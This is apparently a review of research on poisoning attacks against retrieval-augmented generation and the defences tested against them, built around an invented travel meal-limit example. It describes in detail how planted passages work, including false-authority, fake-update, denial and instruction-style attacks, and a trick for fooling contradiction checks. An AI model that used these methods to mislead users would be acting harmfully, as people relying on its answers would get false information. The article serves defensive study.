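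HotpotQA questions usually need facts from more than one article, so a model that receives one passage at a time may not be able to answer them. Even without an attack, RobustRAG answered 55% to 57% of them correctly, compared with 71% to 76% for ordinary RAG. The same problem would arise if an employee asked how much they could claim for a three-day trip, and one passage had the daily limit while another had the rule that travel days count as half.

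Larger groups can help when the relevant passages are next to each other in the ranking. On RealtimeQA, Xiang and colleagues eliminated a seven-point loss of accuracy by using groups of three. But ten passages then produce only four answers, and two planted passages can corrupt half of them. Xiang and colleagues also suggest, but haven't tested, splitting a complex question into simpler ones and running RobustRAG on each.

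Quan and colleagues also measured a larger slowdown than the original figures showed. RobustRAG took 2.4 to 3.6 seconds per question, five to seven times as long as ordinary RAG, which took about half a second. The difference between the two teams' results may come from how they ran the separate calls.

### RAGSentinel

RAGSentinel, Quan and colleagues' own defence, removes suspicious passages and then lets the model read the rest together. A separate encoder processes the question alone and then with each passage, and the change in its internal state represents that passage's effect. RAGSentinel subtracts the average effect of all the passages, which mostly reflects their shared topic. It then finds the geometric median of the resulting differences, which is the point with the smallest total distance to them. A minority of outliers can't move this point far. RAGSentinel discards passages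 that are far from the median or from their nearest neighbours, and gives the model at most half of the original set.

The next table gives attack success rates across the three language models. The tests with two planted passages combined two different attacks.

| Question set | RobustRAG, k' = 1 | RobustRAG, k' = 2 | RAGSentinel, k' = 1 | RAGSentinel, k' = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 6–18% | 20–38% | 3–6% | 7–11% |
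| HotpotQA | 19–40% | 22–52% | 6–11% | 4–12% |
| MS MARCO | 3–13% | 7–23% | 4–9% | 3–10% |

RobustRAG did much worse with two planted passages, as expected from the keyword arithmetic if Quan and colleagues used the keyword version with its default thresholds. RAGSentinel's performance barely changed, but it reduced accuracy when there was no attack. With Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell from 78% to 71% on Natural Questions, from 76% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 86% to 72% on MS MARCO.

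Quan and colleagues prove that RAGSentinel removes every planted passage under certain conditions, including that planted passages make up less than half of the retrieved set and that the encoder places them far enough from honest ones. An operator can't check the second condition without knowing which passages are planted. One of the paper's examples breaks that condition, so the proof doesn't cover it. For a question about withdrawing money from an American retirement account, a planted passage scored 1.84 for distance from the consensus, while two honest lists of questions scored 1.92 and 1.95. The filter removed all three, and the answer was still correct.

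### PRA-RAG

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also looks for a consensus before the model answers. It retrieves eight passages, forms all 56 possible sets of three, and represents each set by its passages' embeddings. For each set, it finds the distance within which more than half of the other sets lie, and it picks the set for which this distance is smallest. The model then receives a weighted average of that set's three embeddings instead of the text.

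If one of the eight passages is planted, 35 of the 56 sets contain no planted passage. If two are planted, only 20 sets are free of them, which is less than half. The guarantee therefore covers one planted passage but not two, even though the six remaining passages would be a clear majority in an ordinary vote.

The guarantee also applies to the averaged embedding, not the answer, and limits the angle by which planted passages can turn that embedding. For Mistral-7B under the PoisonedRAG attack, the average limit was between 70 and 79 degrees, depending on the question set. Cosine similarity falls to 0 at 90 degrees, so these limits allow the embedding to lose most of its similarity to the original. Tan and colleagues write that they don't assume a strict separation between clean and poisoned passages, but in an appendix they introduce such an assumption and call it necessary.

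The measured results are better than the bound. With Mistral-7B and one planted passage, attacks succeeded 1% to 3% of the time against PRA-RAG and 9% to 24% of the time against RobustRAG's keyword method. But RobustRAG gave more correct answers on all three question sets, including 56% against PRA-RAG's 37% on HotpotQA. With Vicuna-7B, another small model, PRA-RAG had both a lower attack success rate and more correct answers.

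Tan and colleagues also tested PRA-RAG with GPT-5-mini, the most recent model in any of these experiments. Attack success was at most 9%, and accuracy under attack was between 41% and 59%. Because outside users can't feed embeddings into GPT-5-mini, a Llama model had to turn the averaged embedding back into words. Tan and colleagues give no figures for GPT-5-mini with ordinary RAG, so the loss in accuracy from using PRA-RAG is unknown.

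### Long answers

Keyword counting suits a short answer like "40 euros", but a list of frequent words loses much of what a paragraph contains. Xiang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to grade generated biographies from 0 to 100. With no attack, Mistral-7B scored 78.4 with ordinary RAG, 64.8 with keyword counting, and 71.2 with adding up probabilities at η = 1. Raising η to 4 gave the best guarantee for this model, a score of at least 51.2 with one planted passage, but that minimum is below the 59.4 the model scored without retrieval.

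### When honest passages are scarce

RobustRAG needs more useful honest passages than planted ones. Honest passages about parking or hotels don't help, because the model replies "I don't know" when given them. A cap on passages per source can help keep k' below the thresholds, but it can't add another honest passage about the meal limit. If the handbook passage is the only honest one about the limit, a single planted passage leaves RobustRAG with one answer of "40" and one of "400".

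RAGSentinel counts all honest passages towards its majority, including irrelevant ones. If the other eight honest passages are about parking and hotels, the handbook might be as much of an outlier as the planted page. In one of Quan and colleagues' examples, the question was which network had broadcast a television episode, and the passage closest to the consensus described an educational video about teenage love.

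Xiang and colleagues think a system cannot answer correctly in such cases if it relies only on the retrieved text. They also reject rank and date as evidence, because an attacker can manipulate both. An employee could settle the matter by checking which page belongs to the official handbook, but RobustRAG, RAGSentinel and PRA-RAG all ignore where a passage came from.

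## ReliabilityRAG: keeping the largest consistent set of passages

Search engines rank results partly by each site's estimated credibility, so a passage's rank is some evidence of how credible its source is. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses this ranking in a defence for AI search. Like RobustRAG, the system asks the model for a separate answer from each passage. It then looks for the largest group of passages whose answers don't contradict each other, and the model reads that group in full.

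### The contradiction graph

The system first drops any passage that leads to the reply "I don't know". A smaller model then performs natural language inference (NLI) on every pair of remaining answers, judging whether one entails the other, contradicts it or does neither. If the model gives contradiction a probability of 0.5 or more, the system records a conflict between the two passages.

These conflicts form a graph, with a point for each passage and a line between each conflicting pair. The system looks for the largest set of points with no lines between them, called a maximum independent set. Ten passages have 1,024 subsets and 20 have about a million, so a computer can check them all in milliseconds.

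If two sets tie for largest, search rank decides between them. Shen and colleagues give an example with five retrieved passages, numbered by rank, two of which are planted. The largest consistent sets are {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 5}, which can't be combined because passages 3 and 5 contradict each other. The system compares the sets in order of rank until they differ, then keeps {1, 2, 3} because passage 3 ranks above passage 5.

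When two sets are the same size, the rule chooses the one whose first passage ranks higher. {1, 9, 10} therefore beats {2, 3, 4} because 1 comes before 2, and the remaining passages are not compared. When the sets differ in size, the larger one wins regardless of rank. The system counts passages, not sources, so three agreeing pages from one attacker count as three.

If the handbook passage is the only genuine one about the meal limit, the graph has two points, "40" and "400", joined by one line. ReliabilityRAG breaks the tie in favour of the planted page, because its similarity of 0.98 ranks it above the handbook. RobustRAG would at least have passed on both amounts, whereas ReliabilityRAG gives the model only the planted page.

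### Theorem 1

Shen and colleagues prove that planted passages are unlikely to enter the chosen set under certain conditions. At most a fifth of the k passages can be planted, which leaves m = k − k' honest ones. Let ε₁ be the probability that the NLI model wrongly reports a contradiction between two honest answers, and ε₂ the probability that it misses one between an honest answer and a planted one. The theorem requires

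ε₁ < μ / m  and  ε₂ < ((1 − μ)m − 1) / ((1 + δ)em)

for some μ between 0 and 1/2 and some δ between 0 and 1, where e is about 2.718. If k is also large enough, the chance of a planted passage entering the set shrinks exponentially as k grows.

With k = 10 and k' = 2, eight passages are honest. A higher μ allows more false contradictions but fewer missed ones. The limits below use δ close to 0, the most lenient choice.

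| μ | Limit on false contradictions (ε₁) | Limit on missed contradictions (ε₂) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.25% | 28.5% |
| 0.25 | 3.1% | 23.0% |
| 0.4 | 5.0% | 17.5% |
| Close to 0.5 | 6.25% | 13.8% |

Shen and colleagues don't report ε₁ or ε₂ for their own answers, so the paper doesn't show whether the conditions hold. The NLI model's published accuracy is about 91% on ordinary sentence pairs and 70% on pairs chosen to be difficult. If ε₁ were 9% and ε₂ were 30%, both would exceed every limit in the table, but the published error rates may not match ε₁ and ε₂. They include confusions between "entails" and "neither", which don't affect the graph, and they were measured on sentences that differ from short answers to a single question.

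The limit on ε₁ also falls as k grows. With 50 passages, ten of them planted, the limit is 1.25%. An NLI model that meets the condition for ten passages could fail it for 50.

For small k, the proof guarantees very little even if the error rates are low enough. One step bounds the chance that false contradictions break up the honest set by exp(−μ(m − 1)/6). With k = 10 and k' = 2, this bound is at least 0.56 for any permitted μ, so the proof can't guarantee a success rate above 44%. With 50 passages, ten of them planted, the bound can fall to 0.04, but trying every subset would then take about 10¹⁵ checks. The true failure rate may be much lower than these bounds.

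Shen and colleagues therefore simulated small cases with 5,000 random graphs per setting. They set the error rates ε₁ to 5% and ε₂ to 20% or 40%. The chance of a planted passage entering a largest consistent set stayed near zero with up to about three planted passages out of ten, or seven out of 20. These error rates are above the theorem's limits for ten passages with two planted, so the simulation is better evidence than the theorem at that size.

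Both the proof and the simulation assume that the NLI model's errors are independent and that every passage is relevant. The second assumption fails in Shen and colleagues' own data. On average, the correct answer appeared word for word in only 26% of the passages for RealtimeQA, 31% for Natural Questions and 19% for TriviaQA, though other passages may have worded it differently. If only three of the ten retrieved passages give the correct answer and one other is planted, the planted passage makes up a quarter of the relevant ones, which is more than the theorem allows.

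### Sampling from 50 passages

For larger k, the system draws small samples of passages, answers the question from each sample, and looks for the largest consistent set among those answers. Shen and colleagues drew 20 samples of two passages from 50 search results. Each passage was 90% as likely to be drawn as the one ranked above it, which gives the first passage a 10% chance in each draw, the 25th 0.8% and the 50th 0.06%. A passage planted in last place has only about a 2% chance of appearing in at least one of the 20 samples, and one in first place appears in nearly four of them on average.

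If planted passages hold a tenth of the total weight, a sample of two passages is clean with probability 0.9² = 0.81. Shen and colleagues calculate that at least half of the 20 samples will then be clean with a probability of at least 97.9%, which they give as the chance of a robust answer. This assumes that the NLI model makes no mistakes, because a simple majority is enough only in that case. Theorem 1 allows at most a fifth of the answers to be corrupted, or four out of 20, and the chance that no more than four samples contain planted text is about 67%.

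### Accuracy with and without an attack

Shen and colleagues ran their tests on 100 questions from RealtimeQA, 500 each from Natural Questions and TriviaQA, and 50 requests for biographies. In most tests they planted one passage at a chosen rank, containing either a false claim or an instruction to give a wrong answer. GPT-4o judged the answers. The table gives accuracy on Natural Questions with ten passages and a planted instruction, with RobustRAG using its keyword method.

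| Model | Defence | No attack | Planted first | Planted tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 56% | 40% | 14% |
| Mistral-7B | RobustRAG | 46% | 44% | 44% |
| Mistral-7B | ReliabilityRAG | 60% | 55% | 58% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 58% | 37% | 10% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | RobustRAG | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | ReliabilityRAG | 60% | 57% | 59% |
| GPT-4o-mini | None | 67% | 31% | 41% |
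| GPT-4o-mini | RobustRAG | 60% | 58% | 59% |
| GPT-4o-mini | ReliabilityRAG | 66% | 60% | 65% |

ReliabilityRAG costs almost no accuracy when there is no attack, which is its clearest advantage over RobustRAG. The results for false claims were similar.

The sampling version's accuracy depends more on where the poisoned passage ranks. With Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA, accuracy was 72% both without an attack and with a planted instruction in the 50th-ranked passage, but it fell to 54% when the instruction was in the top-ranked passage. On TriviaQA, with a false claim in the top-ranked passage, RobustRAG was more accurate than the sampling version for two of the three models.

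ReliabilityRAG produces better long answers than RobustRAG because the model reads whole passages instead of a list of keywords. Without an attack, Mistral-7B's biographies scored 73.5 out of 100 with ReliabilityRAG, 58.6 with RobustRAG and 72.9 with ordinary RAG. With a planted instruction in the tenth-ranked passage, the scores were 71.5, 57.1 and 11.5. Shen and colleagues caution that NLI models are mostly trained on pairs of sentences and may struggle to compare longer answers that make many claims.

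ReliabilityRAG added a modest delay. On one graphics processor, Mistral-7B took a median of 0.61 seconds per question with ten passages, compared with 0.17 seconds for ordinary RAG. With 50 passages, the times were 1.32 and 0.25 seconds. The contradiction tests took 0.03 to 0.04 seconds.

Much of the benefit may come from giving the model fewer passages, however they are chosen, rather than from those tests. Shen and colleagues made the test results random by reversing each one with a probability of 50%. With ten passages, Mistral-7B still answered 51% to 55% of the RealtimeQA questions correctly under attack. With the working test, it answered 68% correctly when the planted instruction was in the first passage and 60% when it was in the tenth, compared with 49% and 12% for ordinary RAG.

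Shen and colleagues also tried an attack on the contradiction test. An answer such as "40 or 400 euros" doesn't clearly contradict "40 euros", so one planted passage can cause the NLI model to miss several contradictions at once. The proof doesn't cover linked errors like these. When the planted passage ranked first of 50, it entered the final set for 72% of the questions, up from 61% for the ordinary attack. Accuracy didn't fall, because the model writing the answer often chose the single answer given by the genuine passages.

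With four of ten passages planted, ReliabilityRAG answered about 52% of the RealtimeQA questions correctly and RobustRAG about 26%. However, Shen and colleagues had first replaced every irrelevant passage with a reworded relevant one, and they put planted passages only in the lowest ranks. *GuardRAG* reports weaker results for ReliabilityRAG with GPT-4o. With three of ten passages planted, attacks succeeded on 14% to 20% of questions, depending on the question set, although the simulation had suggested little risk at that level. With five planted, which leaves no honest majority, they succeeded on 37% to 46%.

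### Search rank as a sign of trust

Shen and colleagues argue that it is hard to manipulate a page into a high rank because search engines have fought manipulation for more than two decades. Someone who wants an AI answer to recommend their car must first get a page into the top results, and that page must then pass the contradiction test.

Shen and colleagues' experiments don't test the first part of this argument, because they put each planted passage directly into its position. They also re-sorted the other passages with a model that scores relevance to the question, instead of keeping Google's order, because Google's excerpts were often incomplete.

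AI search also uses many pages that rank poorly in ordinary search. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) studied the AI-written answers that Google shows with its search results, running 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026. Nearly 30% of the domains cited in AI Overviews were missing from the first page of search results. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) found that more than 40% of the links in AI Overviews were outside the top 100 ordinary results. An attacker may therefore be able to influence an answer without ranking highly.

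Low-ranked sources aren't necessarily worse. Xu and colleagues rated the domains in AI Overviews as more credible overall than the first-page results beside them. However, *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), which compared Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini on 14,212 queries, found that AI search gave less visibility to popular and institutional sites. It also warns that AI Overviews may rely on low-credibility sources for high-stakes questions. *User First Intelligence* (2026) reports an average Jaccard similarity below 0.2 between the three systems' sources, so a page's rank in one system is a poor guide to its rank in another.

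Attackers can also add text to pages that already rank well, as in Zhang and colleagues' attack through sites that anyone can edit. Filtering by rank may keep out a newly created website, but it offers little protection against a new comment on an established one.

In a company's document collection, rank usually measures only similarity to the question. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that search rank may not carry over to such collections, and suggest using the author's seniority, how often people open a document, or when it was last updated. Ranking by seniority might place the handbook above the planted page, but ranking by date would place it below.

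### RADAR

Dates matter because correct answers change. If the company raises its meal limit from 40 to 50 euros, the first page with the new limit contradicts all the older ones, and ReliabilityRAG will probably discard it. *RADAR* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) addresses this problem for web searches that a system repeats over time.

RADAR also starts with one answer per passage, but it measures agreement as well as contradiction. For each pair of answers i and j, an NLI model provides an agreement score M_ij and a contradiction score C_ij, both between 0 and 1. Each passage also receives a centrality score v_i, which is high if the passage agrees with others that have high scores. RADAR then calculates

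S_i = v_i · exp(−i/k)  and  F_i = Σ C_ij v_j / Σ v_j

where both sums cover all the other passages. S_i is the cost of discarding passage i, and F_i is the cost of keeping it. With y_i = 1 for a passage that RADAR keeps and 0 for one that it discards, it minimises the total cost:

E(y) = Σ [y_i F_i + (1 − y_i) S_i] + Σ M_ij |y_i − y_j|

The last sum covers each pair once and adds a penalty for keeping only one of two passages that agree. The problem is equivalent to finding a minimum cut, which divides a network into two parts by removing links with the smallest total weight. Standard algorithms solve it exactly, in time that grows at most with the cube of the number of passages, so RADAR can process 50 passages without sampling.

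RADAR's weights depend much less on rank than ReliabilityRAG's do. RADAR gives the first of 50 passages about 2.7 times the weight of the last, while ReliabilityRAG's sampling gives it about 175 times.

To follow changes over time, RADAR adds its previous answer to the network as if it were another passage. Let π be the average agreement between that answer and the passages from the previous search, and L its average agreement with the new ones. The cost of discarding the old answer is

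S_old = πL / (πL + (1 − π)(1 − L))

If π is 0.8 and the new passages still support a limit of 40 euros equally well, L is also 0.8 and S_old rises to 0.94. If most of them now give 50 euros and L is 0.2, S_old falls to 0.5. A matching formula uses contradictions to set the penalty for keeping the old answer. This memory takes about one kilobyte per question, while an archive of the retrieved pages would need tens of megabytes.

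Chen and colleagues built a test set of 500 questions, each covering several years, with up to 50 web pages per year. The answer changed at least once for 78% of the questions. The table gives results for a DeepSeek model with a planted instruction. Every system except RADAR also received the pages from earlier years.

| Defence | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, planted first | Attack success, planted first | Accuracy, planted 50th | Attack success, planted 50th |
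|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 12% | 87% | 19% | 79% |
| RobustRAG | 68% | 61% | 19% | 67% | 8% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 71% | 54% | 43% | 69% | 6% |
| RADAR | 74% | 64% | 18% | 70% | 6% |

The three defences perform similarly when the instruction is in the last result. When it is in the first, it succeeds more than twice as often against ReliabilityRAG as against the other two, probably because ReliabilityRAG gives the top result so much weight.

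RADAR's memory mainly helps it give the current answer. Removing the memory cut its accuracy from 74% to 54% when there was no attack, but raised the success rate of a planted instruction in first place only from 18% to 20%. Without an attack, InstructRAG, which has the model explain how the passages support its answer, was more accurate than RADAR, reaching 83% when it received the previous year's answer. A planted instruction in first place cut this to 57%.

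RADAR is slow when it calls a commercial model for every passage. In a separate test on RealtimeQA with 50 passages, it took 87 seconds per question, compared with 43 seconds for ReliabilityRAG and two seconds for ordinary RAG.

RADAR fails when the correct answer has too little support. For a question about a FIFA championship, the only useful page for 2016, which named Real Madrid as the winner, ranked second behind a planted page. RADAR discarded the correct page and kept an out-of-date answer from its memory. Legitimate pages can also mislead it. Maria Ressa and Dmitry Muratov shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize, but many pages described the winners so unclearly that the model extracted only Ressa's name, and RADAR gave the incomplete answer.

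The memory could also prolong a successful attack. If RADAR had accepted 400 euros as the meal limit, that figure would stay in its memory after an administrator deleted the planted page. RADAR would count the figure as evidence again at the next search and drop it only if the new passages contradicted it strongly enough.

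## DenialRAG: one poisoned document against five defences

Most planted passages in the tests of RobustRAG, ReliabilityRAG and RADAR stated a false answer or gave the model an order. A planted page can also argue against the correct answer. It might mention that other documents give the meal limit as 40 euros, then offer reasons to reject that figure. In August 2026, Zhurekbay and colleagues tested an attack of this kind, called DenialRAG, and four earlier attacks on eight language models from four companies. They then ran all five attacks against five defences.

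The attacker can add one passage of at most 100 words. They know the question and its correct answer, but not which defence the operator uses, if any. The system retrieves five passages. Zhurekbay and colleagues took 100 questions each from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, and kept only questions that the system answered correctly before the attack.

### Five versions of one false claim

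Suppose the attacker wants the assistant to give the meal limit as 400 euros. A PoisonedRAG passage only states that figure. AuthChain attributes it to an invented authority, such as an audit office. CorruptRAG presents 400 euros as the new limit and 40 euros as the old one. DenialRAG names 40 euros, calls it a mistake and gives a reason for rejecting it. PIA-direct is closer to an order telling the model what to answer.

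Mentioning the correct answer and denying it made DenialRAG more effective, even though the mention could have reminded the model of what it learned in training. When Zhurekbay and colleagues removed the denial and kept only the false assertion, the success rate fell by 17 points on average across four models.

The table gives attack success rates with no defence, averaged over the three question sets.

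| Model | PoisonedRAG | AuthChain | PIA-direct | CorruptRAG | DenialRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 67% | 85% | 49% | 77% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53% | 79% | 87% | 72% | 86% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51% | 73% | 87% | 80% | 85% |
| GPT-5-mini | 47% | 60% | 88% | 77% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 52% | 45% | 46% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 63% | 94% | 84% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 38% | 55% | 79% | 40% |
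| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 43% | 44% | 37% | 52% | 52% |

No attack was the strongest on every model, and newer models weren't always safer. All five attacks succeeded more often on GPT-5.2 than on the older GPT-4o. GPT-5.5 resisted DenialRAG fairly well but gave CorruptRAG's planted answer 79% of the time.

Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that a model can reject a DenialRAG passage if it already knows the correct answer. This helps less against CorruptRAG, because knowing that the limit was once 40 euros doesn't show that it still is. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), who introduced CorruptRAG in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, also argue that language models tend to trust recent information.

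A single planted passage often competes with few relevant ones. Zhang, Chen and colleagues checked the five passages retrieved for each of 50 Natural Questions queries when there was no attack. For most queries, fewer than three were relevant to the answer.

Retrieving more passages didn't help much against DenialRAG. With one planted passage among 20, the attack succeeded on 93% of Natural Questions queries with Mistral-7B and 83% with Llama-3.1-8B. When the models received only the planted passage, the rates were 87% and 86%.

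Some of these rates may be too high, because Zhurekbay and colleagues counted successes with the same matching rule as the PoisonedRAG experiments. That rule counts an attack as successful when a model reports a disagreement between passages, even if the model resolves it correctly.

### How the defences performed

Zhurekbay and colleagues tested RobustRAG, which answers from each passage separately, and four other defences.

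Query paraphrasing rewords the question before retrieval, so a planted passage that copies the expected wording may match the new wording less closely. InstructRAG, which also appeared in the RADAR tests, changes the prompt. Zhurekbay and colleagues describe it as sceptical instructions that encourage the model to evaluate the passages critically.

TrustRAG groups passages by similarity and removes those that seem to conflict with the model's own knowledge or with other passages. AstuteRAG has the model reconcile the passages with its own knowledge before answering.

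The next table averages attack success over the three question sets and six of the models. The defence tests left out GPT-4o and GPT-5.5.

| Attack | No defence | Paraphrasing | InstructRAG | TrustRAG | AstuteRAG | RobustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 53% | 49% | 30% | 50% | 31% | 19% |
| AuthChain | 67% | 64% | 40% | 44% | 40% | 19% |
| PIA-direct | 74% | 73% | 30% | 64% | 26% | 19% |
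| CorruptRAG | 74% | 71% | 42% | 61% | 39% | 20% |
| DenialRAG | 76% | 67% | 47% | 44% | 47% | 18% |

Paraphrasing the question did little because a planted passage about the right subject remains relevant when the wording changes. If an employee asks "How much can I spend on lunch in Lyon?", passages about the meal limit are still relevant, including the planted page.

Every attack had its lowest average success rate against RobustRAG, and the attacker's choice of argument made almost no difference. RobustRAG was again weaker on HotpotQA, where DenialRAG succeeded about 30% of the time, compared with 14% on Natural Questions and 10% on MS MARCO.

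With RobustRAG's default keyword settings, a single planted "400" among five passages always reaches the final prompt. If Zhurekbay and colleagues used those settings, the attack's low success rates would mean that the model usually gave the honest answer, or neither that nor the planted one.

The defence tests measure only how often the attacker's answer appeared, not how often the system gave the correct one. A defence that made the model refuse every question would score a perfect 0%. RobustRAG's results therefore have to be read alongside the accuracy it lost in other tests.

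The averages also hide large differences between models, as the results for DenialRAG show.

| Model | No defence | Paraphrasing | InstructRAG | TrustRAG | AstuteRAG | RobustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 90% | 81% | 87% | 56% | 79% | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86% | 78% | 79% | 51% | 48% | 26% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85% | 76% | 48% | 49% | 33% | 17% |
| GPT-5-mini | 74% | 61% | 20% | 41% | 64% | 14% |
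| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 60% | 22% | 41% | 8% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 52% | 46% | 23% | 26% | 51% | 7% |

AstuteRAG almost eliminated the attack on GPT-5.2 but had no real effect on DeepSeek-V4-flash. InstructRAG cut the rate on GPT-5-mini from 74% to 20% but barely helped Mistral-7B, perhaps because a small model is worse at following sceptical instructions. An operator who switches models would need to test these defences again.

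### Checking passages against the model's memory

With GPT-5.2, AstuteRAG kept the success rates of all five attacks between 4% and 12% on every question set. But many of the questions are about public facts, such as the number of episodes in a television season, which GPT-5.2 may have learned in training. It can't have learned a private company's meal limit unless the handbook was in its training data.

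Suppose a model always answers from memory when a retrieved passage contradicts it. A passage that agrees with its memory doesn't change the answer either, so retrieval can change the answer only when the model has no relevant memory to check the passage against. Giving memory less weight would let some corrections through, but also some planted passages.

A model's outdated knowledge causes a similar problem. If the company raises the limit from 40 to 50 euros, its notice will say that the old figure no longer applies. A CorruptRAG passage makes the same kind of claim but gives the new limit as 400 euros. A model that has learned only the old limit can't distinguish the real notice from the false one, and a filter strict enough to reject the false update may also reject the true one.

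*Socrates-RAG* (Zhao, Zou and Liu, 2026) tested TrustRAG and RobustRAG on 48 invented scenarios about fictional people, archives and storage rules, so the model could not answer from memory. In each scenario, the system first retrieved a provisional notice and several pages supporting the same false answer. TrustRAG was wrong in 24 scenarios and declined to answer in the other 24. RobustRAG was wrong in all 48. Neither could have found the correct answer in those passages, because the record that contained it was elsewhere in the collection.

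The BBC reporter Thomas Germain tried something similar on public AI services in February 2026. In Scientific American's interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he describes publishing an article on his personal website about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs, which cited a contest in South Dakota. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, he got ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to recognise his supposed talent.

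eWeek's *Google's AI Search Crackdown Puts Australian Businesses and Regulators on Notice* (2026) reports that he spent about 20 minutes on the fabricated article and that it affected Google's AI products within 24 hours.

Gizmodo points out that search interest in the subject was flat, which made it easy to dominate. The test therefore shows that one page can determine an answer when no other source covers the subject, but not that it could override several good sources. Google later changed its spam policies to cover attempts to manipulate AI answers. It told users that the new wording only clarified rules it already enforced, according to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*.

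### Sparse attention between passages

Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2026), in *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention*, tried a different defence, which changes how the model processes the retrieved passages. It doesn't depend on the model knowing the answer.

A language model represents each token using information from earlier tokens, through a mechanism called attention. Ordinary RAG puts all the passages in one prompt, so a planted page that comes before the handbook passage can affect how the model represents the handbook's "40 euros".

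Dekel and colleagues block attention between passages. Let r be the position of the token that the model is processing and c the position of a token it might use. The rule is:

A(r, c) = 1 if c ≤ r and at least one of these is true:

- c is in the instructions at the start of the prompt
- r is in the question or the answer
- r and c are in the same passage

Otherwise, A(r, c) = 0. A value of 1 lets the model use the token at c, and 0 prevents it. Ordinary attention requires only c ≤ r.

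The handbook passage and the planted page can no longer affect each other's representations, but the model can still use both when it writes the answer, so it can combine facts from several passages. Unlike RobustRAG, this defence needs only one model call.

Dekel and colleagues tested 1,000 questions from each set, using false claims written with the PoisonedRAG method. The table gives results for Llama-8B.

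| Planted / retrieved | Question set | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, sparse | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 5 | HotpotQA | 68% | 41% | 15% | 23% |
| 1 / 5 | TriviaQA | 47% | 20% | 54% | 69% |
| 1 / 5 | Natural Questions | 41% | 17% | 33% | 37% |
| 3 / 10 | HotpotQA | 82% | 67% | 7% | 10% |
| 3 / 10 | TriviaQA | 66% | 49% | 37% | 41% |
| 3 / 10 | Natural Questions | 55% | 43% | 20% | 20% |

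Sparse attention more than halved attack success on TriviaQA and Natural Questions when one of five passages was false. Accuracy improved less, because some replies changed from the attacker's answer to a different wrong answer. The four-point gain in accuracy on Natural Questions was not statistically significant.

A much larger model, Llama-70B, showed the same pattern. With one planted passage among five, attack success fell from 39% to 18% on Natural Questions, while accuracy rose only from 42% to 44%.

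The reason for the improvement isn't entirely clear. In the main test with one planted passage, Dekel and colleagues put it last, just before the question. Ordinary attention lets each passage draw only on the text before it, so a planted passage in last place can't alter the model's representations of the honest ones. The benefit in that test must come from something else, perhaps from preventing the planted passage from using information in the honest ones. They report similar results with the planted passage first or in a random position.

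Sparse attention was less effective against several planted passages, but it worked well with RAGDefender, a filter that looks for similarities between passages. With three planted passages among ten, the combination reduced attack success to 26% on HotpotQA, 18% on TriviaQA and 14% on Natural Questions.

RAGDefender alone did little when one of five passages was planted, and attacks still succeeded 70%, 43% and 33% of the time on the same sets. With two of five planted, the rates fell to 32%, 25% and 19%, probably because planted passages that resemble each other are easier to find. DenialRAG plants only one document, so this kind of filter has no second copy to find.

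Sparse attention also lowered accuracy when there was no attack, although Dekel and colleagues recovered the loss with brief additional training. Operators can use the method only if they control the model's attention, which excludes models they reach through a commercial service.

### Searching for the missing record

Socrates-RAG, Zhao and colleagues' own method, looks for evidence that the system hasn't yet retrieved, which blocking attention between passages can't supply. The model identifies the competing answers and a disputed fact that would help decide between them. It then searches for that fact and can use the result to write one more search query. If the evidence still doesn't settle the question, the system declines to answer.

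In the meal limit example, the disputed fact might be which policy covers travel expenses. A first search could find a finance department notice that names policy T-12, and a second search for "T-12" could find the official limit. Searching for "meal limit" again might only return more copies of the planted page.

Zhao and colleagues compared Socrates-RAG with a system that wrote ordinary search queries. Both used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, started with the same passages and could make two searches, each returning three documents. Before releasing an answer, both checked that the cited pages contained an official record supporting it.

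Socrates-RAG answered 45 of the 48 invented scenarios correctly, and the ordinary search system answered 38. Zhao and colleagues call the share of correct answers safe accuracy, which was 93.8% for Socrates-RAG and 79.2% for the ordinary system. Socrates-RAG declined to answer the other three scenarios and gave no wrong answers, while the ordinary system gave one.

The evidence for this difference comes from only nine scenarios, because the two systems had the same outcome in the other 39. Socrates-RAG did better in eight of the nine. If each system had been equally likely to win, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be:

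p = 2 × (1 + 9) / 2⁹ = 20/512 ≈ 0.039

One more loss for Socrates-RAG in place of a win would have raised p to 0.18, so the result depends on very few cases.

Both systems solved all 24 scenarios in which one search was enough. Of the 24 that required two linked searches, Socrates-RAG solved 21 and ordinary search solved 14. In seven of the eight scenarios that only Socrates-RAG solved, its first search found the name of an archive or rule, and its second used that name to find the answer. Ordinary search kept using broad terms and retrieved more pages repeating the false claim.

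Socrates-RAG wrote 84% more text than the ordinary system and took 60% longer. The scenarios also favour active searching, because Zhao and colleagues made sure the deciding record existed and two searches could reach it. In smaller tests where the initial documents already identified the record or the type of official source, the two systems performed almost equally well.

### Attackers who adapt

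An attacker who expected Socrates-RAG to look for policy T-12 could plant a forged version of it. The system's final check reads only the text of the cited pages, so a convincing forgery might pass. Zhao and colleagues did not test attacks designed for their method.

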